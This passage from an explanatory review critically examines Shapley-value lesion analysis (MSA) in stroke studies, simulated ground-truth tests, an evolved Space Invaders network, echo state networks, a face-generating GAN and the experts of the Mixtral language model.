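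The form of the predictor can also decide a result in advance. If a linear support vector machine predicts a score directly, its prediction is a sum of weights, so each region's contribution is its weight and every interaction is zero. MSA then adds nothing to an ordinary linear model. If the machine sorts patients into classes instead, interactions can appear when the sum crosses a boundary between classes. But a single boundary can't represent the pair of scales from the first section, for the same reason the Performance Prediction Algorithm couldn't. The success of the linear predictor in 2016 may mean that the brain regions interact little on this scale, or that 72 patients are too few to reveal their interactions.

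In cross-validation, the 2025 random forest predicted correctly for 95 per cent of the held-out patients. Toba and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 80 per cent, obtained by shuffling the scores. However, only 30 of the 272 patients had impaired left limbs, so predicting "normal" for everyone would have been correct 89 per cent of the time. The forest's advantage over that baseline is 6 percentage points.

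Malherbe and colleagues judged their predictor by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The predictor was well above chance but far from perfect, scoring 0.36 for language and consciousness, 0.43 for the right limbs and 0.49 for the left, against chance levels between 0.11 and 0.16. For extinction and inattention it scored only 0.10, against 0.06 by chance, so they sensibly didn't calculate contributions. Prediction failed again when they used only the items most relevant to neglect.

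That failure makes the 2017 and 2020 studies of neglect harder to trust. They calculated contributions to neglect from 25 patients, while data from 394 weren't enough to predict it from lesions. The earlier studies did use dedicated tests, which measure neglect much better than the NIHSS does, and analysing five regions takes less data than analysing 143. But 25 patients can cover at most 1.2 per cent of the 2,048 possible configurations of 11 bundles.

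Toba and colleagues largely accept the objection. They write that MSA overcomes the dependence between lesions mainly in theory, when the data are complete, and that in practice it relies heavily on predictors that this dependence can bias.

### A test with known answers

Researchers can test the methods on simulated deficits, whose causes they know in advance. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* (Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues, 2024) used the real lesions of 581 patients with acute strokes, with the brain divided into 41 areas, but simulated the patients' scores. The score depended on a single area in 41 models, one for each area, and on two randomly chosen areas in another 50. Because the lesions were real, the simulations kept the pattern of damage that blood vessels produce.

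Two areas could work as partners (synergistic models), as backups for each other (redundant models), or against each other, like the pair of scales in the first section (mutual inhibition models). Each kind of model had a binary version, in which areas were either intact or lesioned, and a graded version, in which the score varied with the amount of damage.

They compared four methods:

- *Lesion symptom correlation* (LSC) correlates the amount of damage in each area with the score.
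- *Lesion-symptom mapping* (LSM) compares the scores of patients with and without a lesion in each area.
- *Multi-area pattern prediction* (MAPP) trains a predictor on all the areas, then measures how much worse it gets when one area is left out of the data.
- MSA calculates contributions from predicted scores, in most cases with a regression tree, which predicts by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the damage.

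The first two are univariate and the last two multivariate. In the next table, the first figure in each cell is accuracy, the percentage of areas the method correctly classified as involved or uninvolved. The second is the mis-inference error, the percentage of credit that went to the wrong areas.

| Simulated deficit | LSC | LSM | MAPP | MSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area, binary | 33 / 92 | 48 / 88 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
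| One area, graded | 29 / 91 | 46 / 87 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 7 |
| Two areas, synergistic, binary | 22 / 90 | 35 / 86 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Two areas, redundant, binary | 39 / 91 | 47 / 86 | 98 / 1 | 93 / 12 |
| Two areas, mutual inhibition, binary | 41 / 92 | 47 / 85 | 95 / 1 | 95 / 7 |
| Two areas, synergistic, graded | 19 / 89 | 33 / 87 | 53 / 8 | 59 / 18 |
| Two areas, redundant, graded | 19 / 89 | 33 / 87 | 52 / 9 | 64 / 19 |
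| Two areas, mutual inhibition, graded | 23 / 89 | 45 / 89 | 79 / 17 | 94 / 21 |

The univariate methods nearly always flagged the true area but also many others. With a single binary area, LSM wrongly flagged about 21 of the 40 uninvolved areas. The worst errors were in the temporal and lower parietal lobes, where the patients' lesions overlapped most. Correcting LSM for total lesion size, as some researchers do, raised its accuracy from 48 to 71 per cent in the binary version and from 46 to 62 per cent in the graded one, still well short of the multivariate methods.

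MSA found the true area in all 41 single-area models of both the binary and graded versions. It also found both areas in every synergistic and redundant model. Its sensitivity, the share of true areas it found, dropped to 96 per cent for the binary mutual inhibition models and 85 per cent for the graded ones.

MSA had most trouble excluding uninvolved areas when two areas produced a graded deficit. In the graded redundant models, it gave some credit to about 15 of the 39 uninvolved areas, though together they received only 19 per cent of the total. It did even worse with areas 39 and 44, which researchers have linked to neglect, where its accuracy was 33 per cent, barely above LSM's 29 per cent. MSA also misplaced more credit than MAPP in every graded model and in two of the four binary ones. Zavaglia and colleagues still recommend MSA for its combination of accuracy and speed, since MAPP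 takes more computation.

They then added noise, partly to represent recovery. With a single binary area and 10 per cent noise, MSA misplaced only 4 per cent of the credit. In the binary redundant models, it misplaced 23 per cent with 10 per cent noise and 53 per cent with 50 per cent noise, even though its accuracy in the latter case was 97 per cent. MAPP's figures for that case are hard to reconcile, with an accuracy of 100 per cent and a mis-inference error of 96. Random noise is an easier problem than real recovery, which may favour some regions over others.

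Accuracy is a weak measure here because most areas are uninvolved. A method that implicated no area would score 98 per cent in the single-area models and 95 per cent in the two-area ones. LSC's accuracy rose from 33 to 77 per cent when Zavaglia and colleagues added noise to the single-area models, probably because fewer areas reached statistical significance and because the researchers ignored very small values only in the noisy tests. The mis-inference error is more informative, and by that measure the multivariate methods still have a large advantage.

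Some of the simulations were easier tests than they look. In the binary single-area model, the score is an exact copy of one area's column in the data, so a regression tree can reproduce it with one split, and MSA then gives that area all the credit. The graded redundant models don't test whether MSA can detect one area backing up another. Their score is the average of the two areas' intactness, so losing one area lowers the score by the same amount whatever the state of the other, and the interaction between them is zero.

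The 96 per cent sensitivity reported for binary mutual inhibition is odd for a different reason. Each area's exact contribution in such a system is zero, as in the example of the pair of scales, so a perfect MSA would have found neither area. The reported sensitivity must therefore come from errors in the predictions or the sampling, which leave small values that are counted as discoveries.

MSA and MAPP also benefited from how Zavaglia and colleagues chose the predictor. For each analysis, they trained it in two or three ways, differing for example in how they balanced normal and impaired patients, and kept the most accurate version. They could do this because they knew the true answer, which a clinician doesn't, so the methods are likely to perform worse on real patients.

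### From simulated deficits to real ones

Sperber and Umarova (2024), in *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology*, agree that univariate methods are inadequate but doubt that multivariate methods have solved the problem. Umarova had worked with MSA as a co-author of *Neural correlates of visuospatial bias in patients with left hemisphere stroke* (2018), which applied it to 128 patients and nine regions.

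Their main worry is that the simulated deficits have very few causes. To show why this matters, they simulated a deficit for 180 stroke patients that depended on just one of 116 regions. They analysed it with Lasso, a form of regression that keeps as few regions as possible, and repeated the analysis on 100 random subsets of 120 patients. Lasso found the right region almost perfectly, and still did very well after they added much more noise.

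They then applied the same procedure to the patients' real scores for attention and for copying or constructing shapes. This time the chosen regions changed drastically from one subset to the next. The sample may have been too small, or the deficits may have had too many causes for a short list of regions to explain. The true cause may also have been missing from the data, for example if a stroke cut a fibre tract and the analysis included only grey matter.

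Lasso isn't MSA, and MSA with a different predictor might be more stable. But the regression tree in the 2024 simulations also tends to use few regions, and the iterative procedure is designed to find the smallest set.

Sperber and Umarova also object to treating multivariate results as causal. A few dozen patterns account for almost all the variation in stroke lesions across more than 900,000 points in the brain. If many regions tend to be damaged together and damage to one of them causes a deficit, damage to any of them predicts it, so several short lists of regions can explain the data equally well. Statisticians usually wouldn't draw causal conclusions from a small regression with predictors this closely correlated.

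Zavaglia and colleagues had partly anticipated these criticisms. They point out that the univariate methods failed even without noise, so the absence of noise can't explain the difference between the methods. Their values were similar in size to those from real clinical data, and MSA and MAPP again did better in a few simulations with three redundant areas. But they accept that a real deficit may not consist of a simple cause plus noise.

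The standard errors in the published studies don't settle whether the findings can be trusted. Malherbe and colleagues give almost every contribution a standard error of 0.01, but their bootstrap resamples patients only within each round, for the regions still under consideration. The elimination runs once, and each step depends on the one before. If strokes usually damage two regions together, a small difference between them in an early round can remove one for good, and the standard errors of the remaining regions won't show how close the choice was. Repeating the whole elimination on many subsets of patients, as Sperber and Umarova did with Lasso, would show how often each region is kept.

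## What did lesioning every part of one small network reveal?

In a computer model, an investigator can measure the effect of any combination of lesions instead of predicting it, which avoids the main weakness of the stroke studies. Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned every neuron and connection of a small artificial network that plays a video game, both one at a time and in combination. The network is simple enough for them to trace why the two methods gave different results.

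### The microprocessor

The experiment on a simulated microprocessor mentioned in the first section motivated their work. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles, as if it were a brain. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the usual methods of neuroscience led to a correct picture of it.

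The chip has 3,510 transistors, and its "behaviours" were three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Lesioning a transistor meant forcing it permanently on. A game counted as lost if the chip failed to draw the game's first frame.

| Effect of lesioning one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games lost | 1,560 |
| Two games lost | 200 |
| One game lost | 186 |
| No effect | 1,565 |

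(These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

The 186 transistors in the third row look like specialists, and a neuroscientist might call one of them a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording reject this reading for the reason given in the first section. They blame the choice of behaviour, because starting a game takes many kinds of computation at once. They think they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation.

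Fakhar and Hilgetag blame the single lesions instead, but judging by the transistor counts, MSA would probably have added little. If an investigator removed transistors in random order, on average only 1.25 other transistors would go before one of the 1,560 that every game needs. The game would then fail, unless a later lesion restored it. MSA would therefore divide nearly all the credit equally among transistors that the single lesions had already found, giving each less than 0.1%.

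### A network that plays Space Invaders

In Space Invaders, the player moves along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved the wiring of the network that played the game instead of designing it themselves, using an algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies). NEAT starts with a population of simple networks, keeps the best scorers, recombines them, and randomly adds or removes neurons and connections.

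A separate network, which was never lesioned, compressed each frame of the game into six numbers. The player received the numbers for two frames at a time, because a single frame doesn't show which way a shot is moving. It therefore has 12 input neurons, labelled with negative numbers. It also has six output neurons, labelled 0 to 5, one for each possible action, and the most active one determines what the agent does. The online neuroscience course neuro4ml notes that the network has only one hidden neuron. There are 51 connections between the 19 neurons, few enough for the whole wiring diagram to fit on a page.

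| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Human | 1,652 |
| Evolved network | 337 |
| Evolved network, fed noise instead of the game | 175 |
| Random actions | 148 |
| Evolved network with its connection weights shuffled | 129 |

The network learned something, but it is a weak player. It scores 175 without seeing the game, so only about half of its average score of 337 depends on what is happening on the screen. Fakhar and Hilgetag ran the evolution 32 times and chose the network with the highest score, 1,300. Its later average was much lower, which suggests that luck contributed a good deal to the winning score.

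### Two rankings of the same parts

Lesioning a connection sets its output to zero, and lesioning a neuron removes all its incoming and outgoing connections. The weights stay fixed, so the network can't relearn. Fakhar and Hilgetag ran 8,192 games for each single lesion, in 512 trials of 16. For MSA, they sampled 1,000 orderings of the parts and scored each configuration by its average over 16 games. They analysed the neurons and the connections separately.

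| Element | Lesioned alone | MSA |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 0 | Little effect | Largest contribution of any neuron |
| Neuron −4 | Little effect | Negative contribution |
| Connection from neuron 0 to itself (0→0) | Largest drop of any connection | Largest contribution of any connection |
| Connection from −4 to 0 (−4→0) | Little effect | Negative contribution |

Among the neurons, lesioning input −1 or −9 lowered the score most. Lesioning neuron 4 or −5 improved the score, so single-lesion analysis identified those two as hindrances, whereas MSA identified −4. In both analyses, most elements hardly mattered.

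The single-lesion results also seemed contradictory. Cutting neuron 0's self-connection (0→0) did more damage than cutting any other connection. Lesioning neuron 0 itself did almost no harm, even though it cuts that self-connection and ten others.

### How the agent freezes

Neuron 0 stands for "no action". Input neuron −4 excites it strongly, but neuron 0 also inhibits itself, so in the intact network it stays quiet and the other outputs determine the action. Neuron 4 is one of those that determine it most often. It moves the agent to the right while firing and depends on input from neuron −1.

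Without the self-connection, nothing suppresses neuron 0. Inputs −1 and −4 tend to be active at opposite times. When −1 becomes less active, so does neuron 4, and −4 drives neuron 0 until neuron 0 is the most active output. The agent then stops moving and firing, and its score collapses. If the connection (−4→0) is also missing, neuron 0 receives no strong input that needs suppressing, and the agent keeps playing.

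| Self-connection (0→0) | Input (−4→0) | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Normal |
| Lesioned | Intact | Freezes |
| Intact | Lesioned | Normal |
| Lesioned | Lesioned | Normal |

These outcomes follow the same pattern as the opponents in the first section, with the self-connection as A and the input as B. As this pattern implies, the analysis of the whole network found a positive contribution for the self-connection, a negative one for the input, and synergy between them. Their synergy was the strongest of any pair.

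The pattern is also a paradoxical lesion effect, like the restored orienting in cats. Explanations of such effects in animals often involve the brain adjusting to damage. This network can't adjust, so competition and inhibition must be enough to produce the effect. Fakhar and Hilgetag note that the arrangement is wasteful, because evolution added inhibition to cancel the harmful input when it could have deleted the input.

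Lesioning the whole of neuron 0 looked harmless because it removed the brake and the harmful input together, so "no action" was never selected. Lesioning only whole neurons would not have revealed that the network contained a brake.

But the mechanism doesn't explain why MSA ranked neuron 0 first among the neurons. Fakhar and Hilgetag trace the neuron's contribution to its self-connection, and they count it in MSA's favour that the most important connections belong to the most important neurons. Yet the agent freezes only when (−4→0) works and (0→0) doesn't. Lesioning whole neurons can't produce that state, because the self-connection works whenever neuron 0 is intact, and the input from −4 has no effect when neuron 0 is lesioned.

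The neuron's large contribution must therefore come from configurations in which other neurons also have lesions and neuron 0 helps in some other way, which the study doesn't identify. The single lesion correctly showed that the otherwise healthy network plays about as well without neuron 0, but it didn't measure the neuron's involvement under all conditions.

### Changes in functional connectivity

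Neuroscientists often describe a brain by its functional connectivity, the correlations between the activity of its parts over time. Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated these correlations for every pair of neurons, lesioned the elements one at a time, and added up how much each correlation changed.

The lesions that changed the correlations most also lowered the score most. The elements' Shapley values showed no such relation. An investigator who checked single-lesion deficits against functional connectivity would find that they agreed, and Fakhar and Hilgetag warn that this adds false confidence in the wrong ranking.

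The comparison favours the single lesions because the changes in correlation also come from lesioning one element at a time. A fairer test would run MSA with functional connectivity as the score and compare those contributions with the contributions to playing the game. The agreement may also arise partly because a failing agent's inputs change once it freezes, which changes the correlations among its neurons.

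### How far to trust the numbers

The interactions are less certain than the contributions. The 51 connections form 1,275 pairs, so Fakhar and Hilgetag limited the computation by sampling 100 orders instead of 1,000. That makes each standard error about three times as large, and the interaction formula combines three such estimates. They then kept only the pairs whose interaction lay more than two standard deviations from the mean, a threshold they call arbitrary. If the variation were only noise that followed a bell curve, about 58 pairs would still pass.

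An element could also pass the formal test for paradoxical lesion effects by chance. It passes if it does harm when its partner is lesioned and helps when its partner is intact. According to the mechanism, (−4→0) does harm when the self-connection is lesioned and has no effect when it is intact, so its true value with the self-connection intact should be close to zero. An estimate of zero with random error comes out positive half the time. (−4→0) may really help a little in some configurations, but the pair could have passed by chance, as could any similar pair among the "many" paradoxical effects in the study. The evidence for the central pair is much more secure than for the rest because it doesn't depend on this test. Fakhar and Hilgetag made both lesions and watched play recover.

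The contributions sum to the intact network's score of 337 only if a fully lesioned network scores zero, as the second section explained. Fakhar and Hilgetag's control experiment gives a reason to doubt that it does. They ran MSA on the connections while feeding the network noise, and found that none contributed considerably. But the network still scores 175 when fed noise. If it scored zero without any connections, the 51 contributions would have to sum to 175, an average of 3.4 points each.

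Contributions that small might be overlooked, but it seems more likely that the network also scores near 175 with all its connections cut. It would then receive no input from the game, so it must score the same in the control and in the main analysis. The contributions in the main analysis would then sum to about 162 instead of 337. A network without connections always repeats one action, which can earn points if the action involves firing but earns nothing if it is "no action". Every sampled order includes the fully lesioned network, so the study's data should already include its score.

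The larger limitation is that the study analysed only one of the 32 candidate networks that evolution produced. Lesioning the others would have shown whether a brake on a harmful input commonly evolves or was an accident in this network. Fakhar and Hilgetag suggest that paradoxical effects are not rare, since even a network of 19 neurons produced them, but a single network can't establish how often they occur.

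They propose keeping single lesions, but using them alongside other methods to test a specific hypothesis rather than to draw a map. They cite the example of Inagaki and colleagues, who combined brief disruptions of a motor area in mice with a computational model to test how the area holds a decision in memory.

### Activity is a poor guide to contribution

Recording a network raises a different problem from lesioning it, because a part's activity can follow something the part has no direct role in setting. Jonas and Kording also recorded their chip, and they show five transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as a visual neuron's firing follows a stimulus. None of the five has a direct role in setting that brightness.

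Similar cases exist in animals. The neuro4ml course describes an experiment in which Lopes and colleagues (2023) removed rats' motor cortex, a region whose activity correlates with movement in many studies. The rats learned to cross a row of steps as well as intact rats did. They differed only in that they stopped moving for several seconds when they first met a step that had become unstable.

Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, used MSA to study why neural activity and causal contribution differ. They calculated each neuron's contribution to the output signal at every moment, instead of its contribution to a performance score. These two contributions can differ greatly, since a neuron that adds a large error to the signal contributes a lot to it but harms performance.

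They began with the 30 artificial waves from the msapy tutorial. Doubling the sum of the waves doubled every contribution. Passing the sum through a curve that flattens high and low values (here tanh, which runs from −1 to 1) changed the shape of the contributions, as in the tutorial.

An example with two inputs shows why. If both have an activity of 1, the output is tanh(2), or 0.96, and each input contributes half of it, 0.48. If one input stays at 1 and the other drops to −1, the output is tanh(0), or 0, and the contributions are 0.76 and −0.76. The contribution of the unchanged input rises from 0.48 to 0.76 only because the other input changed, so recording the unchanged input alone would not reveal the rise.

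The main test used an echo state network, in which the connections between neurons are random and fixed, and only the final layer, the readout, learns. The readout multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight and adds up the results. This network had 36 neurons and trained on 2,500 time steps of the Mackey–Glass series, a standard chaotic signal. It then continued the series for 500 more steps, using its own output as input, with a mean squared error of 0.0049.

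The correlation between a neuron's activity and its contribution ranged from positive to negative across neurons. Three neurons, one from each end of that range and one with no correlation, had very similar patterns of activity but much more varied contributions. Neuron 32 was almost silent, with an activity between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet it contributed a lot to the output. The neuron with the largest readout weight varied little in activity but a lot in contribution, while the neuron with the smallest weight varied a lot in activity but little in contribution. The pattern was the same when the analysis was repeated with 50 random seeds, and in a second network, with 100 neurons, that generated sine waves of adjustable frequency.

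Part of this result follows from the readout. A large weight lets weak activity have a large effect on the output, and a negative weight means that the output falls as activity rises. Some of the negative correlations may therefore only reflect the sign of a weight. Comparing each contribution with the neuron's activity multiplied by its readout weight would have removed this effect of the weights. Correlations near zero are harder to explain this way, so they are better evidence for Fakhar and colleagues' explanation that removing a neuron changes how all the others interact.

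The choice of signal also affects the measured contributions. Two chaotic series that start almost identically soon separate, so a lesion that barely changes how the network works can completely change its output 300 steps later. MSA counts that difference as part of the lesioned neuron's contribution at that step. The problem is smaller in the sine-wave network but still present, since a wave that runs slightly slow also drifts out of phase with the original.

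Finally, Fakhar and colleagues retrained the readout after every lesion to keep the damaged network stable. A neuron's contribution then depends on what the retrained readout can't replace, which differs from its role in the original network. They argue that retraining didn't affect the pattern because the pattern appeared with all 50 seeds, but changing the seed doesn't test the effect of retraining. Their analysis without retraining, which is in a supplement, is the relevant comparison.

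These objections concern the size of the gap. The two-input example involves no retraining or chaos, yet it shows that any later step that combines signals nonlinearly can make what a neuron adds to the result differ from what it does. Fakhar and colleagues expect, but did not test, that the gap widens from layer to layer in a deep network until it levels off. They also asked whether a neuron in a network that generates pictures would contribute a specific feature, such as a cat's ears, or something more like a general template.

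## What did it find in a language model and an image generator?

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), members of the same group, applied MSA to Mixtral 8x7B, a large language model, and to a network that generates human faces. They used the face network to take up the question about the cat's ears. Their paper, *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, is a preprint from June 2025, and its public record lists no revised version.

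### A contribution for every pixel

The network that played Space Invaders had one score, but a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, three for each pixel. An element's Shapley mode contains its contribution to each number in the output. The mode has the same shape as the output, so in an image generator it is a picture.

Suppose two elements, F and G, produce a picture of two pixels, and no pixel can be brighter than 1.

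| Intact elements | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0.8 | 0 |
| G | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| F and G | 1 | 0.4 |

F adds 0.8 to pixel 1 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, so it adds 0.5 on average. It never changes pixel 2, so its Shapley mode is (0.5, 0). G's mode is (0.5, 0.4), and the two modes add up to the finished picture.

The additivity axiom also lets an investigator decide later which part of the picture to study, without further lesions. F's contribution to average brightness is the average of its mode, 0.25, and G's is 0.45. This works for any weighted sum of pixels, but not for a judgement such as whether a face is smiling.

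### Faces

The face generator is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. During training, a second network learns to distinguish the generator's pictures from real photographs, and the generator learns to produce pictures that the second network classifies as real. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture through several layers of *filters*, small grids of weights that slide over the output of the previous layer. Dixit and colleagues calculated Shapley modes for 1,987 filters, using 32 generated faces.

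The early filters shaped the structure of the face, and the late ones shaped its texture and colour. Dixit and colleagues call this an inverted hierarchy because networks that recognize pictures usually work the other way round, from edges and textures to whole objects. Much of this pattern follows from the design of such generators. Early layers work on a coarse grid, where each cell later grows into a large patch of the picture. A filter near the end can affect only a few neighbouring pixels at each position, so it has little influence on where features such as the nose go.

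Lesioning clusters of filters was the more informative test. Lesioning one cluster changed the hair colour, and lesioning another closed the mouth of a smiling face. When Dixit and colleagues removed the clusters for the eyes and teeth, a dark patch remained.

Some groups of filters contribute recognizable features, which partly answers the question about the cat's ears. The dark patch suggests that the clusters for eyes and teeth supply the pixels of those features, and that the other filters don't fill the gap with skin or a closed mouth. Removing the smile had a different effect because the rest of the generator could still produce a mouth.

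These removals are good evidence because Dixit and colleagues made them in an otherwise intact generator. The Shapley modes average over every degree of damage, and a generator with half its filters missing may not produce a face, so the modes might not have predicted what happened in the intact network. A simpler method might have found the same clusters, though, such as grouping filters that are active in the same places. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes another alternative, CODEC. It also starts from what hidden neurons contribute to the output, but uses a sparse autoencoder (a network that represents activity as a few active features from a large set) to find neurons that contribute together.

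Thirty-two faces are also too few to reliably show which filters contribute to rare features. If one generated face in 20 had glasses, there would be a 19 per cent chance that none of the 32 did, and the analysis could then not credit any filter with contributing to glasses.

### The experts of Mixtral

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses a few of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). The model adds up the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by the router's scores.

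Mixtral, which the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, has 32 layers with eight experts each and uses two experts per layer for each token. Dixit and colleagues give its size as 56 billion parameters, which is eight times seven billion. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Experts are Equal*, count 47 billion, of which about 45 billion are in the experts. At 16 bits per parameter, the model needs two large graphics processors. Dixit and colleagues ran it compressed to 4 bits per parameter.

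The researchers treated the 256 experts as elements and sampled 1,000 orderings of them. They scored the model on nine subtasks in arithmetic, language identification and naming capital cities, on which the intact model averaged 87.8 per cent accuracy. The paper gives the number of countries in the capital-city test as 20 in one place and 30 in another. This affects the test's precision, because one answer changes accuracy by 5 percentage points in a test of 20 and by 3.3 in a test of 30.

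Experts in the early layers contributed to all the tasks, while those in later layers specialised by domain, with some contributing mainly to language identification. Removing one particular expert in the first layer lowered accuracy by 16 per cent.

Dixit and colleagues then tested the ranking on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems. The intact model solved about 65 per cent of them. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14 per cent, while removing the 40 highest-ranked reduced it to zero.

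### One expert that holds up the rest

Nobody seems to have repeated this analysis on another language model. The closest thing to an independent check is Su, Li and colleagues (2025), *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, which used a much simpler ranking. They ran text through several models and recorded the largest number each expert produced. In Mixtral, one expert reached 5,600, and the next highest reached 302.

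They label it expert 3 of layer 1, and it is apparently the one that MSA singled out. (Layer 1 is the first layer if the numbering starts at 1, or the second if it starts at 0.) Removing it lowered the GSM8K score from 57.3 to 24.3, while removing a random expert had no measurable effect. On eight other tests, the loss ranged from 11 to 42 per cent of the original score. The 16 per cent loss that Dixit and colleagues found is within that range.

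Su and colleagues also explain that such experts matter because they produce a huge output for the first token of a text, and that output persists through the later layers. Those layers then direct much of their attention to that token, which researchers call an *attention sink*. The first token usually carries little meaning, but the model relies on the sink to keep its attention scores in a normal range. In a newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing three such experts out of 6,144 reduced the attention to the first token by about 90 per cent, and the model then repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

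This agreement supports MSA's top result, but it also shows that one pass over some text can find the same expert without any lesions. It weakens the GSM8K test of the top 40 experts too. If this expert ranked near the top, it was among those 40, and removing it alone could have caused more than half of the damage. A better test would leave this expert intact and remove the next 40.

### Would a simpler ranking do as well?

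Dixit and colleagues don't compare their ranking of experts with random removal or with a ranking by how often the router uses each expert. Lu and colleagues had already tested both on Mixtral, along with their own method, which tries all 28 ways of keeping six of the eight experts in each layer and chooses the set whose output stays closest to the full layer's. The next table compares Lu and colleagues' results for the instruction-tuned Mixtral with those of Dixit and colleagues.

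| How the removed experts were chosen | Experts removed | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 64 | 63.5 | 39.8 |
| Closest layer output, on web text | 64 | 63.5 | 48.5 |
| Closest layer output, on maths text | 64 | 63.5 | 58.4 |
| Lowest contributions in MSA | 70 | about 65 | 51 or 56 |

The last figure is 51 if the loss of 14 per cent means percentage points and 56 if it means a share of the original score. Either way, the MSA ranking did much better than chance. MSA did somewhat better than Lu and colleagues' method on web text and worse than it on maths text, although MSA removed slightly more experts. The comparison is rough, because Lu and colleagues used 16-bit weights and took two experts from every layer. MSA took almost nine days, compared with about 30 minutes for their method.

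How often the router chooses an expert is a weaker measure of that expert's importance. On eight multiple-choice tests, Lu and colleagues found that removing the least-used experts did slightly more harm than removing experts at random. *Diversifying the Expert Knowledge for Task-Agnostic Pruning in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, a 2024 paper on the same model, found that merging less-used experts gave better results than dropping them, by 3.7 per cent on average. An expert that the router seldom chooses can evidently still matter, which is a reason to measure contributions directly.

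### Measuring a broken model

When MSA measures the effect of losing an expert, on average half of the other 255 are already missing. Removing the 40 highest-ranked experts reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero, so many of the measurements may come from a model that can no longer do the task.

Lu and colleagues' random removals give an idea of how quickly Mixtral fails.

| Experts left in each layer | GSM8K | Average of eight multiple-choice tests |
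|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.5 | 70.0 |
| 6 | 39.8 | 67.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 61.2 |

With half its experts missing, the model solves almost no maths problems but keeps most of its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 34.

Whatever the order of removal, the drops from a series of removals add up to the total fall in performance. The figures above therefore show when each task's credit would arise, assuming accuracy ends at zero on GSM8K and at 34 on multiple choice.

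| Experts already missing | Share of credit, GSM8K | Share of credit, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a quarter | 37% | 8% |
| From a quarter to a half | 62% | 17% |
| More than half | 1% | 75% |

This calculation appears in neither paper, and it only approximates what happened in the MSA experiment, which used different tasks. The kind of lesion also matters. Lu and colleagues let the router choose two of the remaining experts, so every token still had two. If a lesion instead set an expert's output to zero while the router kept choosing it, the model would fail sooner, because with half the experts gone, about a quarter of tokens in each layer would lose both of theirs.

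The effect on the ranking depends on which column a task resembles. In a task like GSM8K, almost every measurement from the second half of an order is zero for any expert. This lowers all the contributions by a similar proportion, so it doesn't favour any expert, but it wastes about half of the 1,000 orders. The ranking also has little to do with the intact model, because most of the credit comes from measurements with between 64 and 128 experts missing.

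In a task like multiple choice, three quarters of the credit depends on how experts perform in a model that has lost most of the others. The ranking can then be the reverse of what an engineer needs to shrink the model slightly. Suppose removing expert X lowers the score by 2 points while at least half of the model is intact, and has no effect after that. Removing expert Y has no effect at first, but lowers the score by 3 points once more than half of the model is missing. X's contribution is 1 and Y's is 1.5, so Y ranks higher, even though the engineer should remove Y first.

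Chance adds to the uncertainty in the middle of the ranking. If the fully lesioned model scores zero, the average contribution is 87.8/256, or 0.34 points. In a test of 20 capitals at that accuracy, the standard error after 1,000 orders would be about 12 per cent of the average contribution if the model lost its correct answers one at a time, and about 50 per cent if it lost them all at once. Two neighbouring experts in the ranking could easily swap places in a second run.

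The ranking still contains information about the lightly damaged model. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts did much less harm than removing 64 at random, which would be unlikely if measurements from broken models had mostly determined the ranking. The objection applies mainly to experts with middling contributions, and to any claim that the numbers describe how the intact model works.

*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) saves time by ignoring the drops once performance reaches a floor. This doesn't solve the problem, because it treats the ignored drops as zero and leaves the same average. Someone who plans to remove 70 experts would do better to average only over the first 70 removals in each order. Each expert would be among those 70 in about 273 of the 1,000 orders. Dixit and colleagues could try this with the drops they have already measured, and a new analysis would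 need only 27 per cent as many runs.

### Do the later experts specialize?

The claim that later experts divide by domain is based on three domains with different kinds of answers. Arithmetic questions have numbers as answers, while the others have names of languages or cities. Because the last layers are closest to the output, an expert there might contribute to arithmetic by helping to produce digits rather than by calculating. Asking the model to write its arithmetic answers in words would help separate these possibilities.

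Studies of newer models disagree about specialization, partly because they measure different things. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) sorted the subjects of a broad knowledge test into nine domains and looked for experts that ranked among the router's top choices in more than 80 per cent of the domains. It found a "standing committee" of experts that serves all the domains. The study measured how much weight the router gives each expert, not what the model would lose without that expert, so its result does not necessarily contradict the split in Mixtral.

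Several experts can share the routing weight even when one of them contributes most to a given feature. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) examined Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token. In layer 30, the expert with the largest routing weight received on average 23 per cent of the total. But when the study measured the eight experts' contributions to individual features of the model's internal state, the largest contributor supplied 51 per cent.

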